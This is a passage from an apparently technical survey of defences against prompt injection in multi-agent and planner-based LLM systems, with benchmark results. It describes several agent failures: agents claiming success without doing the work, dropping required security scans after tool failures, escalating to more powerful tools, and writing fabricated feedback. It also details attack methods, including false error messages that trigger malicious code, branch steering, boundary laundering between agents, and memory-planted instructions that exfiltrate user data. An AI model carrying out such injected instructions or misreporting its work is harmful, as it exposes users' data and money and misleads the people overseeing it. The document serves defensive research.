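But action collision is the attack an ordinary user is most likely to miss. Someone who has just asked the agent to pay a supplier expects a request to pay one, so they have to notice that the account number is wrong. The request marks the account as untrusted, which should help, but the experiments didn't test whether people notice or understand the mark.

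### Why tasks fail, and what they cost

The researchers read 48 randomly chosen failed runs with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. In 18, the quarantined model gave a wrong answer or the planner stopped too early. Two failed for other reasons, and only one failed because the planner needed text that Trident had hidden.

Better models could therefore fix many of these failures without weakening the isolation. But the count probably understates the effect of hiding text. A planner that could read the files might have chosen the right record more often, even where the isolated planner could have found it by asking better questions.

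A ReplanInject run cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. ReplanInject runs averaged 34 seconds with GPT-4.1 and 96 seconds with Sonnet 4.5. The planner's calls took about 60% of that time, the quarantined model's about 20% and writing the policies about 16%. The monitor and the tools together took less than 6%, so almost all the extra time and money went to model calls.

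### What a false answer can still do

Trident checks that an answer has the right form but doesn't check whether it is true. In the caterer case, an injected line could make the quarantined model name Starbucks as the sender. The planner would look up Starbucks, the monitor would fill in the payment template from a genuine record, and the payment would go through without asking the user. This is branch steering, and it takes only one wrong answer. The policy allows payments only to the company's known vendors, which protects against a stranger but not a dishonest vendor.

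The attacker can also change the amount without using any of the budget. The amount is a hidden payload, so a $50 payment and a $5,000 payment to the same vendor have the same observable trace and count as one under the theorem. Only the policy's $5,000 limit restricts the loss, and a policy can't usefully limit the wording of a drafted email.

Some harmful actions, such as deleting one of the user's files, don't need a value from the attacker. These made up 16 of ReplanInject's 90 attacker goals, and 0.9% of attempts at them succeeded when the researchers granted every request. Attacks worked best on tasks where the content determined which actions to take. These tasks accounted for 148 of the 175 successful ReplanInject attacks on Trident, because the attacker's action looked like another request in the email.

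Each task also starts with a new budget, so an attacker who emails the user every day can influence each task a little. Trident does treat anything an earlier task wrote as untrusted, which prevents a planted instruction from returning later as trusted data.

### Metering private data

The bound limits how untrusted data can affect the agent's plan, but not what the agent reveals. For example, an agent that accepts a meeting invitation reveals to the sender that the user is free then. *Trident* suggests giving each recipient a budget for such disclosures but leaves this to future work. The mathematics would be similar, since Clarkson and Schneider showed that replacing "untrusted" with "secret" and "trusted" with "public" turns the formula for contamination into the formula for leakage.

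Eisenach and colleagues have designed a meter of this kind for L3M, a system for running agents, but have not yet built it. It would give each kind of private data, such as payroll records, its own label and count the data when an agent reads it. Counting data only when it leaves wouldn't identify leaks, because once a model has reworded something, no label shows which parts of the output came from the secret. For each kind of data, the leak can't exceed the amount the agent has read or the amount it has sent since, whichever is smaller. An agent that reads 64 bytes of payroll data and then sends two 50-byte messages can leak at most 64 bytes of that data.

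The design also uses limited choices to protect secrets. One agent holds the private data and has no network access, while another can use the network but can't see the data. The second agent offers a menu of $N$ options, and the first replies with the number of its choice. Each choice reveals at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or one byte for a menu of 256 options, however much private data the first agent has read.

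## Replanning after a failure without reading the failure report: Kaer

When a call fails in Trident, the planner receives only `FAIL`, which is often too little information to fix the plan. The agent should wait and retry if a tool has hit a rate limit, but look elsewhere if a file is missing. A written report could include the reason, but it would also let whoever writes it give the planner instructions.

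This problem is common in multi-agent systems, where an orchestrator splits the user's task into subtasks, gives each one to a specialised agent and uses the replies to decide what to do next. *Kaer*, a November 2026 paper by Tushin Mallick, Evan Rose and colleagues, presents a system of the same name in which an agent that fails can explain why only by choosing reasons from a fixed list.

### How an orchestrator replans

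*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical orchestrator with no defence against this. It directs four agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. It also keeps two records. The task ledger contains known facts, guesses and a plan in ordinary prose. In the progress ledger, the orchestrator records before every step whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what to tell that agent.

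A counter goes up whenever the team loops or stalls. Once the counter passes two, the orchestrator works out what went wrong, updates the facts and rewrites the plan. It does this using the agents' replies, which it reads in full.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that a false error message can lead such a system to run malicious code. In the paper's simplest example, a user asks to see a file whose text imitates a permission error and claims that the file can only be opened by running it as a program. The file-reading agent reports this error to the orchestrator, which has another agent run the file.

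With 2024 models, a web version of the attack ran the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the orchestrator. Older injection templates almost never worked. Triedman and colleagues attribute the difference to metadata, such as status and error reports, which orchestrators use to decide what to do next. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but another agent then wrote some and the system ran it.

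### ControlValve: limiting the flow in advance

The same group later built ControlValve, a defence for orchestrators of this kind. Before any agent starts work, a model reads the task and writes a graph of which agents may follow which, and plain-language rules for each connection. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, every action must first pass a deterministic check against the graph. A model then judges whether the action's content and context satisfy the rules. If the first model wrote a rule too loosely, the rule stays that way for the whole task.

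When an action fails a check, ControlValve can choose a different agent, but only within the original graph. Like a fixed plan, it therefore has difficulty when a task turns out to need an agent that nobody expected. Mallick and colleagues consider two solutions and reject both. A graph that covers every agent the task might need would permit almost anything. Writing a new policy from the agents' outputs each time would let those outputs control the policy.

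### Choosing a reason from a list

Kaer trusts the orchestrator, the planner and the tools, but assumes that any agent working on a subtask may be malicious. It makes no difference to the planner whether somebody built the agent to attack or a web page with injected instructions has taken it over.

The planner starts with a minimal plan. Each subtask gives one agent an instruction, a set of capabilities and any earlier outputs it needs. A gateway between the agents and the tools blocks every call outside those capabilities. When an agent finishes, it reports either success, with its output, or failure. A failure report has two parts:

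- One or more failure conditions from the fixed list, which go to the planner.
- A progress report in free text, which says what the agent found and where, what it ruled out and where it stopped. The orchestrator returns this report to the same agent if it tries the same subtask again. The planner and the other agents never see it.

A malicious agent can write anything it likes in a progress report, but it can only send the report to itself.

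The planner receives each condition as a failure template, a fixed text that describes the problem and suggests repairs in order. There are 13 templates. Agents can report 12 of them, and the gateway reports the other one when an agent returns nothing in time. Here are four:

| Failure condition | Meaning | First repairs to try |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint transient fault | A tool failed temporarily, for example because of a rate limit | Run the subtask again, then split it up |
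| Capability not granted | The subtask needs something its agent may not do | Change the capabilities, then change the agent |
| Input artifact absent | A file or earlier output that the instruction assumes is missing | Connect the subtask that produces it, then add one that fetches it |
| Information not found | The agent searched everything it can reach without success | Narrow the target or name another source, then add a subtask to find the source |

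The idea is the same as FIDES's endorsement of small typed answers, applied to error reports.

### From a failure to an accepted repair

The planner can change the plan only with seven repair operators:

| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs a subtask again |
| Revise-directive | Replaces its instruction |
| Rescope | Replaces its capabilities |
| Reassign | Gives it to another agent |
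| Insert | Adds a subtask |
| Prune | Removes a subtask |
| Rewire | Adds or removes a connection that passes one subtask's output to another |

The suggested repairs are only advice. When choosing a repair, the planner can use the user's request, the list of agents, the policies, the current plan and the record of earlier repairs, but nothing that an agent wrote.

The operators alone don't make the plan safe, because a planner that can add and remove subtasks can build almost any plan. The orchestrator therefore checks the result. For subtask $j$, let $A_j$ be its agent and $K_j$ the capabilities it may use. Let $C_{A_j}$ be the capabilities that agent offers, $C_T$ those the user has allowed for the task, and $X_j$ any extra ones the user has since approved for that subtask and agent. A plan is valid if every subtask meets four conditions:

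1. The agent offers the capabilities: $K_j \subseteq C_{A_j}$.
2. The user has allowed them: $K_j \subseteq C_T \cup X_j$.
3. If the subtask receives another agent's output, that agent's policy allows its output to go to $A_j$.
4. A later subtask uses its output, unless it is the last subtask.

The planner also can't change subtasks that have already finished.

Here is how one repair could work, in an example loosely based on one of the paper's test tasks:

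1. A user wants the average sale for each shop. The request mentions a web page that matches shop codes to names. The initial plan has a terminal agent run a sales script and a coder calculate the averages, but it leaves out fetching the page.
2. The coder finds codes but no names. It reports "input artifact absent" and notes in its progress report how far it got with the sales figures.
3. The orchestrator counts the failure against the task's repair budget, which is the number of failures it may try to repair, and passes the template to the planner.
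4. The planner proposes two operators. `Insert` adds a web-browsing subtask at position 2, which moves the coder's subtask to position 3. `Rewire` then connects the new subtask's output to the coder.
5. The orchestrator applies both operators to a copy of the plan and checks it. Without `Rewire`, the repair would fail the fourth condition because nothing would use the web page. If the user hadn't allowed web browsing, the orchestrator would ask for permission now.
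6. The repair passes, and the copy replaces the old plan. The browsing agent fetches the page, and the coder tries again with the sales figures, the shop names and its own progress report.

If a repair fails the checks, the planner receives the reason and tries again. The orchestrator abandons the task after a fixed number of rejections in a row, or if another failure occurs after the repair budget runs out.

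The permission check in step 5 is useful even without an attacker, because agents tend to switch to more powerful tools when something fails. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 scenarios. Each scenario offered three narrow tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes failed temporarily, for reasons unrelated to permissions. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. In Kaer, a planner that did the same would have to ask the user before going beyond the task's policy.

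### How far a failure report can steer the plan

Mallick and colleagues don't measure a malicious agent's influence in bits, but the length of the list allows a rough calculation. Choosing one of 12 conditions conveys

$$\log_2 12 \approx 3.6 \text{ bits}.$$

An agent may also report several conditions at once. There are $2^{12} - 1 = 4{,}095$ possible combinations, so one failure can convey almost 12 bits. A repair budget of five, for example, would allow a total of about 18 bits if each failure reports a single condition, or 60 bits if each can report a combination. Kaer limits the number of failures but, unlike Trident, doesn't set a budget in bits. These figures also leave out what an agent can convey by choosing to claim success or to stay silent until the timeout.

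Many of these combinations probably lead to the same repair, and every repair has to pass the checks. But an attacker who knows the templates can report whichever failure will suggest the repair it wants. Suppose a malicious agent wants to read the other agents' results. It reports "input artifact absent", and the first suggested repair is to connect the agent to another subtask's output. It repeats this until nothing new arrives and then claims success. The user never has to approve anything, because no repair goes beyond the task's policy.

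Mallick and colleagues accept that Kaer limits this attack but does not prevent it. Each report uses part of the repair budget, and the planner may respond by giving the subtask to another agent. The agent can also receive only outputs that the policies allow, so the protection depends on how strict those policies are.

### Results on Cintra

Most existing benchmarks don't require an agent to change its plan, so Mallick and colleagues built one called Cintra. It has 14 tasks in a simulated environment, each with an obstacle that the user's request doesn't mention:

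- In five tasks, an agent or tool fails or has limits. One asks for the prices of 30 products from a shop that restricts how many requests a single client can make.
- In five, the necessary agents or steps are unknown at the start. One involves a failing software build in which fixing each error reveals the next.
- In four, the location or format of the data is unknown. One asks for a quarterly revenue figure that appears only on a web page for investors.

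Cintra also has 14 attacker objectives, including locking a database, ending the task early and running a script that sends the user's files to an outside address. The agent that reads files is malicious in every attack, and in Kaer it chooses whether to report success or failure. The researchers ran each of 164 suitable pairs of task and objective five times, giving 820 attacked runs for each system and model. They also ran each task five times without an attack.

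| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6 Terra | Tasks completed without attacks, Sol | Tasks completed without attacks, Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% | 64.3% | 65.7% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 60.0% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 34.3% |
| ControlValve without its written rules | 42.2% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
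| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% | 91.4% | 78.6% |

The version in the second row differs from Kaer only in letting the planner read the failing agent's own explanation, so comparing the two shows how much the templates contribute. Although this version kept the repair operators and policy checks, successful attacks rose from 63 to 199 with Sol and from 98 to 194 with Terra. With Sol, attempts to add an unwanted rule to a database succeeded 90% of the time with free text and 5% of the time with templates.

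The loss of usefulness without free text is less clear. With free text, Sol completed 10 percentage points more tasks, but Terra completed almost 6 points fewer. With only 70 runs each, Terra's difference amounts to four runs.

ControlValve is better at blocking harmful instructions than at detecting missing steps. With Sol, almost no attack got it to run a malicious script, whereas 6% to 7% of such attempts succeeded against Kaer. But 80% of attacks that left out an agent the task needed succeeded against ControlValve, as did 59% of attempts to end the task early, while neither kind succeeded against Kaer.

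Kaer solved the same eight tasks with both models. The remaining tasks mostly depended on details that a template can't express, such as where to find the data. For example, if the file-reading agent finds that the revenue figure is on the investors' page, the planner receives only the fact that the information wasn't in the files. With Sol, Magentic-One completed every run of the tasks with unknown data, while Kaer completed 55%.

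*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measures how much such details help coding agents. When the only feedback was that verification had failed, models fixed between a third and a half of their mistakes in one round. One round of feedback that named the failing tests worked as well as about three rounds that didn't.

Kaer's results were much worse with the third model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kaer blocked 79.9% of attacks, about the same as ControlValve's 78.7%, and completed only 41.4% of tasks, the lowest share of the five systems. In about a third of the failed runs, every agent had reported success.

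### When an agent claims success

Kaer replans only after a failure. If an agent reports success, the orchestrator stores its output unchecked and passes it to any later subtask that needs it. The planner still doesn't read the output, but the next agent does, and it has tools. A malicious file reader can return output that includes an instruction to run a script, and the coder may obey it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found the same weakness between agents that each use CaMeL.

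An agent can also reply "Done" without doing the work. This was the most effective attack on Kaer with Sol, succeeding 34% of the time. Kaer hides results from its planner, so the planner couldn't notice that there were none. The attack never worked against Magentic-One with the same model, because that orchestrator reads every reply.

To separate the two routes, the researchers also tested malicious agents that always reported failure and ones that always claimed success. Kaer was most secure against agents that always reported failure, which is good evidence that the templates work. Against those that always claimed success, it blocked 86.6% of attacks with Sol and 87.0% with Terra. The 92.3% in the main results is therefore partly due to the attacker not always choosing its best strategy.

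Mallick and colleagues then added a model that checks every claimed success. It reads the user's request, the subtask's instruction and inputs, and the agent's output. If the output doesn't satisfy the instruction, the model selects one or more failure templates, and the planner repairs the plan as usual. Against agents that always claimed success, the check raised the share of blocked attacks to 96.8% with both GPT models. Task completion stayed about the same with those models and rose from 29 to 38 of 70 runs with DeepSeek.

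Most of the remaining successful attacks aimed to have the malicious agent's subtask given to a particular agent. The check correctly rejected the malicious output, but the planner responded by choosing the agent the attacker wanted.

The check reads text the attacker wrote, so the attacker could inject instructions to accept a bad result. Mallick and colleagues argue that the check still gives the attacker no new influence over the planner. If the check accepts the result, Kaer proceeds as it would have without a check. If it rejects the result, the planner receives only templates the agent could have reported itself.

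That argument is sound, but it covers only the planner. The agents that receive the output depend on the check being right, so the measured success rate of 96.8% doesn't guarantee protection against every possible text. The paper reports no test of an attack written to fool the check. In the *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* experiments, models reviewing finished software did barely better than chance, though spotting an empty "Done" or an order to run a script should be easier than finding a subtle bug.

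### Attacks that only make a tool fail

An attacker can influence replanning without writing anything. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. An attacker whose application shares the scanning service's quota uses up that quota. The scan fails with a genuine error, and the agent, looking for another way to finish the task, uploads the report unscanned.

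The researchers call this a workflow security downgrade. They tested seven models on 12 kinds of task involving file changes, uploads and database queries, each with a required protection such as a backup, a scan or an access check. Some of the 756 runs had no artificial failures, some had random failures, and some had failures aimed at the protection. Agents dropped a protection after a failure in 9 of 247 runs with random failures (3.6%) and in 41 of 249 with targeted ones (16.5%). The rates differ partly because the random failures interrupted fewer runs. In 39 of the 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so the user might not notice anything had gone wrong.

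Agents also acted without the required protection in 33.5% of the runs that had no artificial failures, so failures were not the only cause. GPT-4.1 mini skipped the protection from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted failures, while DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36. Several of the models were old by late 2026, so the overall rate is weak evidence about current ones.

In a second experiment with four models, agents dropped protections about equally often whether the tool reported its status as failed (43 of 143 runs), incomplete (44 of 143) or unknown (48 of 142). In 68 runs, the agent went ahead even after a verification tool returned authentic evidence that the protection was missing.

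Kaer's templates would not prevent this kind of attack, because the failure they report is real. Kaer's validity conditions control which capabilities a subtask uses and where its output goes, but none requires a particular subtask to stay in the plan. If the scan fails and the planner removes it, the remaining plan, which uploads the report unscanned, can still be valid.

Ma and colleagues address this with ARGUS, which attaches each requirement to the action it protects instead of to a step in the plan. Before an upload, software looks for evidence that the file was scanned successfully. The agent can use any scanner, but the evidence no longer counts if the file has changed since the scan. An agent can also submit a new plan for ARGUS to try on copies of the files. ARGUS checks the requirements again when each action runs, in case something has changed since the trial.

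In a separate experiment with 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection happened without the defence, and none happened in the 576 runs with it. When the protection service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if ARGUS also reported what was missing and suggested a safe alternative. This feedback is more detailed than Kaer's templates, but it comes from trusted software, so a malicious agent can't use it to write to the planner. The protection covers only tools that ARGUS controls, and somebody has to specify in advance what each sensitive action requires.

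## When one plan's results feed another plan: Multi-CaMeL and SPA

Kaer keeps an agent's text away from the planner, but the agent's output still goes to the next agent, which may have its own planner. A second planner can therefore use results that were hidden from the first. This can happen within a task, when one agent calls another as a tool, or between tasks, when a user's new request builds on earlier results. Multi-CaMeL (October 2026) deals with calls between agents, and SPA (August 2026) deals with later requests.

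### An attack on three protected agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies switched off. An orchestrator could call a database agent, which ran queries, and a notification agent, which sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to message Julie on Slack with a summary of all job applicants. The database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address.

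Simplified, the orchestrator's plan was:

```
info    = database_agent("Retrieve the job applicant information")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this", info, Text)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie via Slack: " + summary)
```

The injection didn't change this plan or the database agent's plan, because neither planner read the data. But a child agent treats the agent that called it as its user. The last line put the summary into the notification agent's instructions, so its planner read the injected text as part of a trusted request and added a `send_email` call to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

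They also prove that the problem is general. If a user can ask any agent to call one of its tools and pass the result to another, then in every system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool, some request lets untrusted data change a plan. If the agent that reads the data has a child, it can put the data in the child's instructions. If it has only a parent, it can return the data to the parent, which can call it again with the data in the new instructions.

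Protecting each agent separately still stops attacks that have to take over the agent reading the data. In one such attack, public data contains an instruction for a database agent to query a private database as well. This attack failed in all five trials against agents running CaMeL.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL splits each call to a child agent into two parts, `message` and `variables`. The child's planner reads `message`, which contains the instructions. The planner can't read the values in `variables`, but its program can fetch them by name when it runs. The parent's interpreter blocks any call whose `message` depends on a tool's output, even if the tool is trustworthy. Values in `variables` keep their capabilities, so a policy on where data came from still works after the data passes through several agents.

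Suppose an orchestrator has one child, a finance agent, and its plan has one branch:

```
email = read_email(from="Jane")
found = ask_quarantined("Does this contain an invoice?", email, yes/no)

if found:
    finance_agent(message="Pay the invoice in doc", variables={doc: email})
else:
    finance_agent(message="List our unpaid invoices", variables={})
```

Both messages are fixed text that the orchestrator's planner wrote before anyone read the email. The finance agent's planner can turn each into a plan without reading it either. Replacing the two calls with those plans gives a single plan for the whole system:

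```
email = read_email(from="Jane")
found = ask_quarantined("Does this contain an invoice?", email, yes/no)

if found:
    account = ask_quarantined("Which account should we pay?", email, Text)
    amount  = ask_quarantined("How much?", email, Number)
    pay(account, amount)
else:
    list_unpaid_invoices()
```

If the finance agent called child agents, the same replacement would work for those calls, and so on down the tree. The finance agent doesn't have to write its plan until the orchestrator calls it. The email can't affect that plan, so the security argument is the same as if the plan had existed from the start.

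An attacker who controls the email can make `found` true or false, and so choose which of the two calls runs. Multi-CaMeL allows this, which is called branch steering. The attacker can't make the system email a stranger, because neither branch contains that call. If the orchestrator could instead send the finance agent the message `"Do what this says: " + email`, the agent's plan would depend on the email's wording. There could be as many plans as there are possible emails, and nobody could write out the system's plan before reading the email.

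As in ordinary CaMeL, the attacker can still change `account` unless a policy checks where its value came from. The implementation also inherits the flaw described earlier. CaMeL's interpreter misses some ways a branch can influence a value, so it may accept a message that depends on hidden data through a branch. An attacker could exploit this only if the planner had already written such a branch.

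### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested security on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each environment's tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average, ranging from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 36.1% with GPT-4.1. With CaMeL applied to each agent separately, the average was 0.2%, and every successful attack used boundary laundering. No attack succeeded against Multi-CaMeL.

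The drop from 0.2% to zero probably understates the value of the separation, because AgentDojo's injections were designed for single agents. The tests also used no attacks that adapt to the defence.

The researchers measured usefulness on the same tasks without attacks and on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four other agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The table shows the share of tasks completed. "Separate" means CaMeL applied to each agent without the new rule.

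| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, separate | AssetOpsBench, Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, separate | MultiAgentDojo, Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
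| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo figures cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. The researchers left out the tasks it refused, which it may have done because it recognised a security test.

The paper calls the further drop in scores under Multi-CaMeL modest. That fits AssetOpsBench, where the new rule lowered scores by 3.2 percentage points on average, and Fable 5 on both benchmarks. But on MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 13 to 16 points on top of the 34 to 40 they had already lost under ordinary CaMeL.

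Most failures happened because a plan had to be complete before the agent saw any data. Some occurred between agents. For instance, when a child agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it would return data for other dates, and the parent's program would continue with the wrong data. An ordinary parent agent could have read the reply and objected.

A task can also count as completed when it was done badly. In one MultiAgentDojo task, the user asks the agents to visit two people's websites and send each person feedback. An injection on the sites failed against Multi-CaMeL, and the paper counts the task as completed. But the orchestrator's planner had written the feedback into its program before any agent opened the sites. It told Dora that her site had a "clean design" and informative content, although the page contained only a line of introduction, her email address and the injection.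 The rule did not require this poor plan, since a quarantined model could have read the pages and written real feedback.

The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each child has one parent and starts fresh with every call. If a child remembered earlier calls, untrusted text from one call could influence its plan in the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, groups Multi-CaMeL with designs that maintain restrictions on data across agents and tasks.

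### Injections that wait

Agents with long-term memory have this problem across requests. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a note telling it to name Harbor Clearing as the recipient in future expense summaries. Someone later deletes the note. When the user asks for a summary in a new session, the agent still names Harbor Clearing instead of the correct company.

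They tested this kind of attack on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in a later session in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the combination of system and model. In more than half of all cases, it followed the rule and also completed the task with no sign of trouble. In the first session, the agent had been asked to adopt a working convention, which made it easier to plant a rule. Both models date from 2025.

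*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that stay dormant until the user discusses something valuable. A malicious email plants an instruction in an email assistant's memory. When the user later mentions a subject such as tax or health, the assistant emails what the user wrote to the attacker. The researchers improved the malicious emails with an automated search. Even after 100 harmless sessions, the attack worked 80% to 100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and 15% to 85% of the time with GPT-5-mini.

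Integrity labels could help, but only if they last as long as the data. According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run. *MemLineage* instead attaches a label to each memory entry, so text from an outsider stays untrusted in later sessions.

Das and colleagues also tested labelled memory. Once the agent had read its inbox or an untrusted memory, their version treated the whole session as tainted and blocked the agent from sending anything. No attack succeeded, but because of label creep, the agent could no longer read an email and reply to it without help.

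### What SPA stores between requests

SPA avoids this by showing the planner that a stored result exists but not what it contains. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a malicious instruction.

After Monday's request, SPA stores the result in three parts:

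| Part | What it contains | What can use it on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the result is, why the agent fetched it, which fields it has and which request produced it | The planner |
| Value | The invoice details, including anything the attacker wrote | Tools and the quarantined model, after the plan retrieves it |
| Label | How trustworthy and how confidential the value is | The software that checks the plan |

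Monday's planner wrote the description as part of its plan, before any tool ran, so the attacker couldn't put text in it. The description might identify the result only as an Acme invoice with an account number and an amount. That is enough for Tuesday's planner to write a plan that retrieves the invoice and uses its fields in a payment.

SPA checks the whole plan before running any tool. When a plan retrieves stored result $\alpha$ into a variable $x$, the variable gets the label

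$$\lambda(x) = \lambda_{\text{stored}}(\alpha) \sqcup pc,$$

where $pc$ is the program-counter label of the current branch or loop. In the invoice example, the stored label is $\mathbf{U}$, so $\lambda(x) = \mathbf{U}$ even if Tuesday's request and plan are fully trusted. If the payment tool requires trusted arguments, SPA rejects the plan. Unlike in the test by Das and colleagues, the taint affects only steps that depend on the invoice, so another request that day could still send an unrelated email.

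SPA would also reject payment of a genuine invoice, because it has no way to endorse untrusted data. If a plan fails any check, the request ends, and the planner gets no error message or second attempt. This prevents an attacker from using failures to influence a new plan, but a small mistake can also end the task.

### Planning with tools that may not exist

A malicious tool's description can also bias the planner. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on an earlier defence, IsolateGPT. The user wanted taxi fares, and two fare calculators were available. One tool's description contained an instruction to leave out the other tool, and the planner followed it.

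SPA has an optional mode, based on ACE, that hides the descriptions. A model reads only the user's request and invents the tools it would need, such as one that loads a document. These are called abstract tools, because they have a name, a description and defined inputs and outputs but no working code. The planner writes its plan with them, and SPA then looks for real tools to do each job:

1. SPA compares the descriptions of each abstract tool and the installed tools, and keeps up to three that are similar enough.
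2. A model considers each candidate separately and decides whether it does the same job. Because it sees only one candidate at a time, a tool's description can't tell it to reject another tool.
3. If the tools match, the model writes code to convert the inputs and outputs. That code runs in a restricted environment, because the model has read the installed tool's description.

A malicious tool can't add steps to the plan, but its description can still be good enough to get it chosen, and it then receives whatever data the plan sends it.

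If any abstract tool in the plan has no match, SPA abandons the request before running anything. When Li and colleagues tested ACE on requests that each needed one tool, matching succeeded in 55% to 82% of cases, depending on the models. If each match in a five-tool plan independently succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

### How SPA performed

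AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so *SPA* introduces AgentDojo-MQ. It splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five requests, with later requests depending on results from earlier ones. On both benchmarks, *SPA* tests each version of the system with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, over 949 attacked runs.

| Version of SPA | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attack success | AgentDojo-MQ, tasks completed | AgentDojo-MQ, attack success |
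|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tools, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Real tools, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Abstract tools, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Abstract tools, label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| Real tools, no label checks, planner reads stored values | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

Hiding stored values from later planners lowered task completion on AgentDojo-MQ by only 3.4 percentage points, although the effect varied widely. Showing the values raised completion from 56% to 81% on banking tasks but lowered it from 70% to 50% on travel tasks. Planners could usually find what they needed from the descriptions. Without label checks, plans retrieved an earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where a suitable one existed, or 80.1% if cases where the earlier request had failed to store anything are included.

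The label checks reduced the completion rate far more, from 62.5% to 35.3%. They rejected about 45% of plans, usually because untrusted data would have reached a tool that required trusted input. With abstract tools, about three quarters of runs failed because SPA couldn't match a tool. Even these runs' low completion rates are overstated, since AgentDojo counts five banking tasks as completed when the agent does nothing.

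The 0.2% attack success rate comes from two runs, and SPA had already rejected the plan in both, so these were scoring errors. But the experiment is a weak test of delayed attacks. The injections weren't written to work through memory, so only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even when later planners could read the stored injections. The main reason to expect SPA to stop a delayed instruction is therefore its design, which never gives the planner the stored text. A test with the adaptive emails from Das and colleagues would be more informative.

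### What may instruct the next planner

Multi-CaMeL trusts text that the parent's planner wrote without seeing any results. SPA trusts the user's new request and the descriptions that earlier planners wrote. When SPA plans with real tools, it also relies on the tools' descriptions.

In SPA, untrusted information can become trusted through the user, who may see a result and write a new request based on it. If a result on Monday falsely reports that Acme has changed banks and the user types the new account number on Tuesday, SPA treats that number as trusted. This works like endorsement, but the user sees no prompt warning that the number came from an outsider. Multi-CaMeL has no person between one planner and the next, so a result can affect the child's instructions only by determining which of the parent's prewritten messages is sent.

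Both designs can pass text along as data. A reviewing agent can send its report to a second agent, which can have a quarantined model summarise it or extract a value. But if the reviewing agent reports that the database needs repairing before the tests will run, the second agent's planner can't read this and decide to repair it. The repair can happen only if one of the planners had already allowed for that case. The same restriction prevents an orchestrator from reading the caterer's email, finding an unexpected request and assigning it to the right agent. In SPA, a user can't ask the agent to carry out a list of steps it found yesterday, unless the planner can guess the steps from the description.

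Das and colleagues measured a related loss when they limited an assistant's memory to what the user had written. The restriction blocked nearly all attacks, but the assistant could no longer remember its own suggestions, such as a plan it had proposed for the coming weeks. With one type of memory, its success rate on tasks that depended on those suggestions fell from 95% to 25%.

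## Tests on tasks whose plan depends on the data: AgentDyn and ReplanInject

Most of the results so far come from AgentDojo, which seldom requires an agent to change its plan. Its tasks take about 3.5 steps on average, and an agent can usually work out those steps from the request alone. For instance, to pay a bill in a file, the agent reads the file and then sends the money, whatever the file contains. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan loses little on such tasks, so it can score well even if it prevents replanning. Two benchmarks from 2026, AgentDyn and ReplanInject, test replanning directly.

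### Twenty tasks or six

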